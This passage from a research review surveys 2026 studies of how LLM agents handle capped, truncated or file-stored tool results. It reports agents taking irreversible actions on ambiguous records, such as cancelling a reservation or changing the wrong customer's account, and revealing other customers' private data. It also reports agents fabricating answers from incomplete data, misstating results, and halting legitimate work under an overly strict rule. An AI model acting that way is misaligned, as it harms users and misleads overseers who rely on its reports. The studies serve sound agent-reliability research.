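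Petrova and colleagues found no sign that agents use pagination. Their software connects Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other coding agents to seven outside services and shortens any response that is too long. In their logs, no agent requested a second part before going on to its next step. Petrova and colleagues don't report how many responses were too long, so it is unclear how many chances the agents had. They also say that the finding does not carry over to the logs of two other teams, which shared only summary statistics about file searches that could neither confirm nor refute it.

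An agent can also recover missing text by searching again with a narrower query. In the runs Kumar and Pandey studied for *TurnCost*, most agents did this when they received a notice that output had been cut, with advice to narrow the search. Only one of the 468 such notices was followed immediately by the end of the run, and no agent responded by repeating the same command. These agents clearly reacted to the cuts, even though they did not paginate. The logs don't show whether they then found the missing text.

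Agents are less reliable when the limit appears only in a tool's description. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records. Many of the search tools returned at most five results, a limit given in their descriptions. A model that got five calendar events still sometimes assumed there were no others and answered from those. Styles and Miller report that misuse of search has become less common since 2024 but still occasionally causes errors in the best models. They also had to raise one cap from 5 to 200 because some tasks asked for the person with the fewest assignments, which no agent could work out from five results at a time.

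Some tools cut results without notice. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology tools, mostly databases, that an agent could query through the ToolUniverse platform. The audit confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the result misrepresented or lacked something the task needed. In 77 of them, the fault lay in the database's programming interface or in the code connecting it to the agent. The agent generally told the user when a service was unavailable or refused access, but often didn't mention that a limit might have cut the result. The researchers chose tools with suspected problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

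Agents may not notice that data is partial, because it looks like an ordinary answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), most agents that made up an answer after receiving incomplete or malformed data had never repeated the call. Agents that retried at least three times made something up in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%. An agent that suspects a problem is probably more likely both to retry and to admit failure, so retrying may not be what made these agents more honest.

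### Choosing what fits

If agents rarely ask for more, the first part of a result has to contain what they need. Petrova and colleagues treat the choice of what to send as a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable load a bag can hold. Suppose a search finds $N$ items. Item $i$ takes up $c_i$ tokens and has an estimated value $v_i$ to the agent, and the result may contain at most $B$ tokens. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the tool sends the item and 0 if it doesn't. The tool should choose the $z_i$ that

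$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i z_i \le B$$

A quick method is to add items in order of value per token until no more fit. This can go wrong when items differ greatly in length. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the tool would add a 200-token record worth 3 before a 900-token record worth 9, because the short record has more value per token. The long record would then no longer fit. File names are short and similar in length, and Petrova and colleagues found no measurable benefit from solving the problem exactly for their lists.

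The harder part is estimating the values before anyone knows which item the agent needs. The best simple estimate they tested counts the words that a file's path shares with the bug report. If no word repeats, the score is

$$v_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{n_i\,q}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of shared words, $n_i$ the number of words in the path and $q$ the number of words in the report. Suppose the report on the online shop consists of the words "shop checkout wrong total discount code". The path `shop/checkout.py` has three words, counting "py", and shares two with the report, so it scores $2/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.47. The abandoned `archive/checkout_2023.py` shares one word out of four and scores 0.20. Keyword ranking would therefore put the live file first, whereas directory order put the archive first.

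On the 500 Python bug reports, keyword ranking put the right file first in 35.0% of tasks, compared with 24.2% for directory order. Adding folder depth, file type, file age and whether the file's name closely matched the report lowered the rate to 30.2%, though Petrova and colleagues had expected it to rise. They think these signals pushed down correct files in unusual places.

Keyword ranking also returned an empty list in about 14% of tasks, because no file path shared a word with the report and every file scored zero. Falling back to directory order in those cases raised the overall rate slightly, to 35.8%.

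### Being in the list and being first

Ranking the right file higher in the list did not make models more accurate. Petrova and colleagues took 100 tasks in which the search had found the right file, gave five models the bug report and the list of paths, and asked each model to name the file. Keyword ranking raised the share of lists with the right file on top from 50% to at least 70%.

| Model | Correct with directory order (%) | Correct with keyword ranking (%) |
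|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8 | 82.5 |

Each model's accuracy changed by less than three points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that a model can pick out the right file from anywhere in the list, so the list only needs to include it.

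The test's design favoured that conclusion. The prompt told the models that the right file was in the list, that they should ignore the list's order, and that they should prefer paths containing words from the report, so they were largely redoing the keyword ranking themselves. They also only had to name a file, without opening any. An agent that opens the first file and builds on what it reads, as in the shop example, could still do worse with a bad order.

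Rank also affects which files are listed when the cap is tight. In this experiment, even the smallest budget, 1,000 tokens, had room for at least the ten highest-ranked files. Among the 279 tasks in which the search found the right file, a cap of ten files would have dropped it in 14.0% with directory order and 6.8% with keyword ranking and the fallback. A cap of one would have dropped it in 57% and 36%, respectively.

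The largest loss came earlier, in the 221 tasks where the search missed the right file. Only 136 of the 500 lists reached the search's limit of 50 files, so in at least 85 of the 221 failures the list was already complete and a second page would have been empty. In one of the 221 tasks, the bug was in Django's `conf/global_settings.py`. That path has no word in common with the report, so an agent could find the file only by searching for something else.

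*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how well an agent does when it can't get functions that a search left out. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, had to complete tasks in simulated apps by calling the apps' functions. It completed 46 of 60 tasks when given exactly the functions each task required, and 23 when given only the 16 functions that a search method ranked highest.

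On the 21 tasks where the 16 functions selected by the search method included every function the agent needed, it succeeded every time, so the unnecessary ones did no visible harm. On the other 39 tasks, it succeeded twice, compared with 26 times when it had the right functions. It also used about twice as many tokens in total with the search method's selection, partly because it kept trying to call functions it didn't have.

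A developer should first measure how often a tool's results include what the agent needs. Improving the order of results helps mainly when the cap on results is tight enough that the order determines which ones are included.

### Two reservations under one name

A coding agent that misses a file usually loses time, but an agent that misses a record before making a permanent change can do more damage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give the example of a user who asks a travel assistant to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The system contains two reservations under that name, FR-5113 and FR-5832, and a cancellation is permanent, so the agent should find out which one the user means.

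The experiment used 16 requests of this kind, from fields such as travel, and varied only what the search returned. Each agent had tools to search, open a record and take the irreversible action. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents, based on models from many companies, and three of the newest models, running each one 80 times with each type of result. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent took the action.

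| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
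| The first of two, and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the result gave a count of two matching reservations and in 20% when it listed both, although either result shows that the name fits more than one reservation. Most agents understood the count, since they gave the right number when Zhao and colleagues asked separately how many records matched. Most of the agents that answered correctly still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

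When the result included the count, agents could find the second record with one more search. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of runs in which they opened that record first and in 73.9% of runs in which they didn't. The agents chose whether to look, so some of this gap could reflect cautious agents looking more often. But when Zhao and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same request, the rate of acting was still about 48 percentage points lower in runs where the agent opened the second record.

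The newest models opened the counted record in every run and never acted. Raising the reasoning effort of an older model, gpt-oss-120b, had a similar effect.

| Reasoning effort | Opened the second record (%) | Acted with two records (%) | Acted with one record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 95 | 100 |
| Medium | 79 | 14 | 100 |
| High | 95 | 3 | 96 |

The model still carried out almost every request when only one record matched (last column), so it had not simply become reluctant to act. Reasoning helped it follow up on a sign that something was missing.

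What the user says also affects whether agents look. Among 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on clear requests, the average rate of acting despite a count of two rose from 65% to 78% when the request ended with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva". GLM-4.7 changed the most. Without the user's assurance, it opened the second record in 79% of runs and acted in 9%. With the assurance, it opened the record in 5% and acted in 95%.

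A false assurance had the opposite effect when it concerned the record the agent was about to change. In another set of tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it was empty when its record showed one item. Among 27 earlier agents, the false claim lowered the rate of acting from 67% to 28%. These agents stopped about as often when the record gave a count as when it listed the folder's contents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record in front of them but trust claims about other records. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways.

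Some of the agents that had held back became more willing to act when they could undo the action, but this did not lead agents to consistently tell the user what the result left out. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

### What no agent can notice

When nothing signalled a second reservation, even the newest models acted in over 90% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that better reasoning can't solve this problem. Imagine two situations, one with a single matching record and one with two, and suppose that every lookup the agent is allowed to make returns the same results with the same probabilities in both. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the probabilities that the agent acts in each situation before asking the user anything. Then

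$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$$

The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. The agent starts with the same instructions in both situations, so it is equally likely to make any given first lookup. That lookup returns the same results with the same probabilities, so the agent is equally likely to have any given text in its context afterward, and equally likely to make any given next move. The same reasoning applies to each later step until the agent acts or asks a question. If the situations differ slightly, so that the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them, then $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ also differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

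The equation forces a trade-off between guessing and asking needless questions. Suppose one request in 100 has a hidden second match. An agent that always acts will guess in that one case, and an agent that always asks will ask users 99 needless questions. An agent that asks half the time will still guess in half of the cases with a hidden match and ask about 50 needless questions. Even a very intelligent agent can't ask only when there is a second match.

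Adding an instruction or a second model to review the agent's work doesn't remove this limit if the models still see only the same text. Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if more than one record fits. With only the first match visible, the instruction lowered the rate of acting by more than 20 points for 23 of the 36 earlier agents, even when there was just one record. But no agent's rate with two records differed from its rate with one by more than 9 points. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about capped results in general. A stronger model can correct its own misreading of a result, but it can't supply information the tool left out about whether the result is complete.

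The agent can overcome the limit only by getting new information, from another lookup or from the user. The agents in Petrova and colleagues' logs could have requested the second part of a result, so the proof doesn't justify their failure to do so.

### When two customers share a name

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents on a hidden match in tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postcode and returns only the first match. No two of the 500 customers in the original data share both, so the original benchmark never exposes this flaw. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the original customer to 87 retail tasks. They then ran the tasks with 13 earlier agents, while another model played the person asking for help.

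When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed the wrong customer's records or used that customer's payment method in 23.2% of conversations, and revealed that customer's private data in 92.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better, changing the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations. In the earlier experiment, both had opened every record the tool counted, but here the tool gave no count. More reasoning didn't help much. gpt-oss-120b changed the wrong account without questioning it in 19 of 87 conversations at low effort, 17 at medium and 15 at high.

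The researchers then compared several versions of the tool, this time with a user who could give a street address if the agent asked. Where the order of the two customers could matter, the table shows the average across both orders.

| What the tool returned | Wrong account changed (%) | Other customer's data revealed (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
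| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with partly hidden addresses | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| No account until the user's street matches | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |
| No second customer in the data | – | – | 66.0 |

When the search returned every match, agents made wrong changes less often, but they often read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. The partly hidden addresses masked digits of the house number but showed the street name. Agents read out both streets so the user could choose, and they named the other customer's street in 63.7% of the conversations where the researchers could check. The table's column for revealed data doesn't count these cases.

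The street check avoids this by doing the comparison on the server. If two customers match, the tool requires a street address and returns an account only when the address fits exactly one of them. If the user is truthful and knows the address, the agent never receives the other account, so the two zeros follow from the design. The agents also completed about as many tasks as they did when no second customer existed, which the design did not guarantee.

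The check does not prove who the user is, because anyone who knows the address can pass it. The researchers did not test users who lied about their street or didn't know it. They also didn't test whether simply telling agents to ask for the street would work as well.

A stricter rule without better information was much less successful. In one version, the tool added a note that other users might match, and a new sentence in the company's policy required agents to treat the customer's identity as unresolved until the user supplied something that identified a single account. This stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from changing the wrong account, but only because they stopped making changes. Even when there was no second customer, they completed only 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67. The agents couldn't look up anything that distinguished the safe cases from the dangerous ones, so the rule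 blocked both.

### What a cap should report

A tool that cuts a result should state in the result itself what it omitted, as exactly as it can. The newest models responded far more to a warning next to the record than to the same limit stated in the tool's description. An exact count also works better than a general warning that more records may exist. With the general warning, the three newest models acted in only 4%, 13% and 6% of runs with just one record, where the request was legitimate. With a count, they acted when there was one record and held back when there were two.

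A search that stops at its fiftieth match can't give the total number of matches without searching further, but it can report that it stopped early. Leaving out this warning when the list is complete prevents needless caution.

A count is less effective with older or cheaper models, many of which ignore it. Before an irreversible action, Zhao and colleagues recommend showing the agent the competing records or checking them on the server. When the records belong to different people, a server check is better because it keeps private data out of the tool results.

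Many existing tools discard the information an agent would need to recognize that a result is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Of the 211 non-benchmark tools that capped their results, 85 gave no sign that more records existed. In 73 of those 85, the underlying service provided such a sign, but the code connecting the service to the agent dropped it. For example, Stripe's payment service has a field showing whether a list of customers continues, but the tool for agents leaves that field out. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the proportion may not hold more widely. Nearly all of the 85 return at least ten records, which would be enough to show both Sophia Silvas. The Model Context Protocol has no field for marking a tool's result as partial, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding one.

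A count of missing records is not enough if the cut removes the same kind of information every time. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* describes a harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. In 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. In 742 calls whose results were cut, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time, but another field that came later in the text reached it only 4.7% of the time. Cutting whole records instead kept every field in the remaining records, so the agent could at least see what kind of information to ask for.

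Agents also need to distinguish between kinds of empty results. *SilentProbe* (2026) found that some services return nothing both when no record matches a filter and when they don't support the filter. An agent can tell the two apart by repeating the search without the filter, but one model that did this then reported the unfiltered results as though the filter had worked. Services could make the second search unnecessary by reporting an unsupported filter as an error.

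## Whether agents read output that is stored in a file

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing long tool output in files, but the only evidence it found for this was accounts from two companies, one of them Cursor. Experiments from 2026 show that agents often answer without opening text they could read with one tool call. The resulting loss of accuracy ranges from none to large, depending on the model.

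### Search results in a file

Sen and colleagues found the largest loss. They gave agents 116 questions about details in long records of past conversations, such as a user's preferences or the order of events. They tested five models, each in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, and in a harness from the model's maker. Each agent had either keyword search or semantic search, and the harness either printed the results in the context or wrote them to a file for the agent to read or search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

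| Model and harness | Keyword, inline | Keyword, file | Semantic, inline | Semantic, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 83.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
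| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

Keyword search beat semantic search in all ten rows when results were delivered inline, but it lost its lead when they were stored in files. Its average fell from 83.8% to 72.5%, while the average for semantic search stayed at about 72%, with five scores rising and five falling.

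The harness affected the results as much as the model did. GPT-5.4 lost 38 points with keyword search in Codex but fewer than 3 in Chronos. Across the five models, keyword search lost an average of 17 points in the model makers' own harnesses and 6 in Chronos, possibly because Chronos put fifteen passages in the context before the first search, so an agent that never opened a file still had some evidence. Codex did very well with files in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, so a general weakness with files can't explain its drop here.

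Sen and colleagues suggest that reading output from a file takes more work than reading a message, because the agent has to find, open and combine text, and that some agents do this unreliably. But they did not trace individual runs, so their scores can't show whether an agent ignored the file, searched it badly or misread it.

#### Adding unrelated conversations

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the results inline and varied how much irrelevant text surrounded the answer. Each question came with 5, 10, 20 or 30 past conversations, or with all 39 to 66 of them, always including the ones the agent needed. Accuracy did not fall steadily as conversations were added. Across the nine combinations of model and harness with complete results, average accuracy fell from 84.5% with five conversations to 83.6% with all of them for keyword search, and from 81.5% to 79.0% for semantic search.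 The researchers drew new irrelevant conversations for each size, so chance may explain some of the rises and falls between sizes.

The last step of this experiment appears to repeat the inline condition of the first, but some scores are very different. With keyword search in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.2% and 81.9%. The paper doesn't explain this. In the second experiment, Opus also did better in Claude Code than in Chronos, the reverse of the first experiment's result, and semantic search beat keyword search in five of the nine combinations. The 38-point fall in Codex is larger than any of these discrepancies, but most other differences in the table are not.

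#### Keyword or semantic search

Sen and colleagues don't claim that keyword search is better in general. The answers to their questions often appear word for word in the text, which suits keyword search. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that, for code, merging a keyword ranking with a semantic one beat semantic search alone on 539 held-out queries. When agents did the searching, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search tool.

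Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, merge the two rankings with a common rule that scores a passage $d$ by its position in each list:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{keyword}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{semantic}}(d)}$$

The rule favours passages that both methods find. A passage ranked third in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030, while one ranked first in one list but missing from the other scores only 1/61, or about 0.016.

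The main weakness of keyword search is that the searcher has to know the right word, but a language model can overcome this by guessing it. *Embeddings vs. Grep* reports that when a query names no code, keyword search performs as well as a semantic index if one call to a language model first guesses the missing names. An agent looking for the shop's discount code could likewise guess "voucher".

### One result in two files

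In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues recorded what each agent opened, which is necessary to find out why delivering output in a file lowers accuracy. They used PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and always gives the same output for the same input.

The researchers started with 200 multiple-choice questions, each about a quantity the agent had to compute, such as the acidity of a solution. They re-ran every simulation and dropped 42 questions with faults such as a wrong answer key or missing units. In the remaining 158, the wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate is not enough. A PHREEQC user with eight years of experience tried 75 of them, got 60 right and 2 wrong, and found no matching option for the other 13.

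The agent writes an input file, runs the simulator and saves the letter of its answer. In the inline condition, the harness puts the simulator's report in the agent's context, keeping only the first and last 50,000 characters if the report is longer than 100,000. In the file condition, the agent gets an index of the report's sections instead.

The agent can also ask the simulator to write chosen quantities to a second file. The report gives the result to as many digits as the answer options, and the second file gives the same result to more digits.

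In one question, the agent had to choose the pH of pure water after a little sulphuric acid is added, from the options 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and requested the pH in a separate file. The index listed a section called "Description of solution" starting at line 118 of the report, and line 120 gave the correct pH, 2.751. The agent never opened the report, although it was under 7,000 bytes long. It read 2.75065 in the separate file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When the report was inline, the same model chose 2.751.

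Zhang and colleagues call it evidence substitution when an agent leaves the tool's main report unopened and answers from output that it defined itself. When the report was delivered as a file, GPT-5.2 left it unopened in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%.

The GPT models often truncated numbers instead of rounding them. In some runs, the agent saw a number that would give the right option if rounded but a wrong one if truncated. GPT-5.2 chose that wrong option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31. Sonnet chose it in 1 of 35. In one typical case, an agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

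### Computing, seeing and answering

A wrong answer alone doesn't show where a run failed. The agent may have simulated the wrong thing, never looked at the right number, or looked at it and still chosen badly. Because PHREEQC is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues could tell these apart by re-running all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 runs and searching every tool result the agents had received. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they measured three rates:

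- $p$, the share of runs in which the agent's simulations printed the right value;
- $s$, the share of those runs in which the agent saw it;
- $c$, among the runs in which the agent saw the value, the share in which it answered correctly.

If $u$ is the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without seeing the value, for instance by picking the nearest option, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u$$

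The table gives each rate as a percentage. The first column of results covers all 158 questions.

| Model and delivery | Correct answers | Computed the value ($p$) | Saw it ($s$) | Answered with it ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, inline | 76.6 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, file | 73.4 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2, inline | 67.7 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2, file | 58.0 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
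| GPT-5.1, inline | 65.8 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1, file | 55.5 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, file | 90.3 | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |

For GPT-5.2, the product $p\,s\,c$ is about 60% with inline delivery (0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953) and about 47% with files (0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824). Lucky answers offset a little of this drop, so accuracy on the numeric questions fell by 11.4 points. The researchers attribute 7.7 of those points to the last step, where the agent had seen the right value but did not choose it. Another 2.5 points come from agents that computed the value without seeing it. In most of those runs, the agent answered from a file it had written that contained a different quantity, such as a logarithm.

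This corrects an earlier explanation from the same group. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) found the same loss for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* and attributed it to trouble navigating long reports. When the group later checked 30 of the losses by hand, only one involved the wrong section of a report. The automatic labels can be wrong because the right number can appear on a line about something else, but they matched hand-assigned labels in 52 of 58 runs.

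#### Holding the simulation fixed

In ordinary runs, the agent writes a new simulation each time, so a difference in scores could partly reflect better or worse simulations. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues cut off each of GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 numeric questions just after its first successful simulation. They then continued each run twice from that point, once with the report inline and once with the index. Both versions had the same history, files and instructions, and neither could run the simulator again.

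Over three repeats, GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report inline and 61.8% with the index, a loss of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was just as large for reports short enough to fit inline in full (75.4% against 65.2%). On the 84 questions where the report contained the right value, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%.

This is the best evidence that delivery itself causes the loss, though it covers only one model. In the ordinary runs, the tool descriptions also differed, with the inline version discouraging further reading and the file version requiring it. The pooled loss in those runs was 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.2 loss was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models.

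### Telling the agent which file to trust

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents lose points because they read the wrong file or because they round badly. In one version, they described the report as authoritative and told the agent not to answer from its own files, which should help if it was reading the wrong file. In a second, they explained how to round and told the agent not to drop digits, without naming a file, which should help if the problem was rounding. In a third, they added no instruction but put the report inline whenever it fitted within 100,000 characters.

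| Version | GPT-5.2: report unopened (%) | GPT-5.2: correct (%) | GPT-5.1: report unopened (%) | GPT-5.1: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 57.0 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Index, told how to round | 55.1 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 56.6 |
| Index, told which file to trust | 0.0 | 66.8 | 1.6 | 61.7 |
| Report inline if it fits | 5.3 | 67.9 | 1.1 | 61.8 |

When told which file to trust, agents that saw the right value answered correctly about 99% of the time. With the rounding instruction, they still dropped digits in about 70% of the cases where doing so mattered. Knowing which file to trust made GPT-5.2 as accurate as it had been with inline output. GPT-5.1 remained about five percentage points less accurate than with inline output, for reasons unrelated to how it answered once it had seen the right value.

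An agent that opens the report may still answer incorrectly if it also reads its own file. In the 12 runs where GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 saw both the report's version of the number and a version that truncates to a wrong option, they answered correctly only 3 times. The successful instruction both pointed to the report and ruled out the other files, so the experiment can't show which part made it work.

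The misleading extra digits also explain only part of the loss. When the researchers counted every truncated answer as correct, GPT-5.2's loss fell from 8.4 points to 2.8, but GPT-5.1's fell only from 10.8 to 8.5.

To name a file, a developer must know which one is authoritative. Putting short reports inline doesn't require knowing this, and with GPT-5.2 it also used slightly fewer input tokens per question (59,700, compared with 61,800 for the index alone and 65,700 for delivering everything inline). File delivery can save many more tokens with other models. In the group's earlier paper, the index reduced input tokens by 11 to 57% for the three strongest models, with no loss of accuracy.

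#### When the wrong file does no harm

Evidence substitution is harmful in these experiments because answering the questions correctly requires the precision that the report gives. In a version without answer options, GPT-5.4 had to give the number itself, and the grader accepted small deviations. The agent didn't open the report on 97 of 145 questions and read a file of its own each time. It got 57% of those questions right, compared with 65% of the questions on which it opened the report. This gap doesn't measure how much substitution reduced accuracy, because the agent chose which reports to open and there was no inline run for comparison.

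The same problem could arise in the online shop. Suppose `scripts/replay_orders.py` saves a report of what each customer paid, and the agent writes its own file of totals, not rounded to the nearest cent. Either file will do for finding orders that are wrong by several dollars. But if the agent compares its unrounded totals with the payment records, it may report hundreds of errors that don't exist.

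### Why some models lose nothing

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within one point of their inline results when Zhang and colleagues delivered the report as a file. The detailed records suggest that Sonnet's and GPT-5.4's scores barely changed for different reasons.

Sonnet opened files of its own in 63% of runs, but it usually opened the report too. When it saw both versions of a number, it answered correctly in 32 of 33 runs. Opus may behave similarly, but there were too few detailed records to check.

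GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes as the weaker GPT models, but its simulations happened to be right more often with file delivery, which hid the effect of those mistakes on its score. When it was told which file to trust, its score rose to 81.6%, about eight points above its results with either kind of delivery. A developer who compared only final scores would have concluded that GPT-5.4 had no problem with stored output.

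Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 50.0% to 27.8% for a different reason. It spent so many steps reading parts of the report that it often never answered. It used up its 24 steps without answering in 80 of 158 runs, compared with 33 when the report was inline. Of the 46 readable answers it did save, 44 were right.

A model may lose accuracy with one kind of stored text but not with another. In McMillan's database experiment, GPT-5.2 did slightly better when it had to look up the schema in files (83.8%) than when the schema was in the prompt (82.0%). One difference is that those agents had no second version of the schema to answer from.

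Zhang and colleagues could not determine why Sonnet is more careful. They ran the Claude models without extended thinking and the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort, so agents that reason longer might open the report more often.

### Answering from the preview

Agents also skip reading when they have no file of their own to return to. Roh and Han studied 12,000 runs on three sets of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The search tool returned five short extracts, and the agent had to call a second tool to read a full passage. The extracts resemble the preview a harness shows when it saves long output to a file.

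With gpt-5-mini at its lowest reasoning effort, the agent often answered without opening any passage. Roh and Han tried three remedies. The first was a stricter prompt that forbade answering before reading. In the second, the harness rejected any answer given before reading and sent the agent an instruction to open a passage first. In the third, the harness responded to such an answer by pasting the top passage into the conversation.

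| Question set | Answered without reading (%) | Correct: original | Correct: stricter prompt | Correct: rule | Correct: text pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 21.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.4 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue | 65.5 | 34.2 | 37.4 | 43.6 | 38.1 |

Only the rule helped on all three sets. With the stricter prompt, agents still left many answers unread (48.1% on MuSiQue). In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, an instruction worked almost perfectly, but that instruction named one particular file and the agents repeatedly saw it in their tool results.

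Some of the answers that agents gave without reading the file were legitimate, because the original prompt allowed them to answer from an extract that contained the exact answer. But many were guesses. Roh and Han examined 980 wrong answers that agents gave without reading the file in runs without the rule. In 58.5% of these cases, the first 300 characters of the retrieved passages contained no trace of the answer.

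Surprisingly, pasting in the text worked much less well than making the agent fetch it. This may be partly because the text arrived as a message from the user. In one run, the model thanked the user for the additional context and asked whether to re-evaluate instead of answering. But in a follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions, presenting the text as a tool result raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 40.0%, while making the agent read the passage itself gave 43.0%. Roh and Han suggest that choosing to read commits the agent to using the text, though they don't consider this proven. In these tests the text arrived after the agent had tried to answer, so the results are not evidence against ordinary inline delivery.

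#### More reasoning does not always mean more reading

At medium effort, gpt-5-mini read more reliably, and the rule no longer helped. With the rule, accuracy on samples of 100 questions stayed at 95% on HotpotQA but fell from 90% to 83% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 74% to 70% on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, every answer that the rule turned from right to wrong came from a run that reached its ten-step limit. Forcing an agent to read can therefore lower its accuracy if it already reads enough.

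Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, read less often when it was given more thinking. When Roh and Han gave it a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, the share of questions it answered without reading anything rose by 5.7 to 42.6 percentage points, depending on the question set. The number of correct answers fell by 44 to 73 per 1,000 questions. These are small, cheap models, and they may already know some of the Wikipedia facts, so larger agents working with private files could behave differently.

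Without knowing the right answers, a developer can use the logs to measure how often an agent searches and then answers without opening anything. Roh and Han propose using this rate to decide when to turn on their rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises recording which parts of a stored output the agent loaded.

An agent that rarely opens stored output is not always making a mistake. In coding experiments by Fan and colleagues, agents recalled stored results 0.54 times per task with a 32,000-token context limit and only 0.007 times with a 128,000-token limit, but they had already read each result once.

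## Whether agents question wrong results and use unexpected ones

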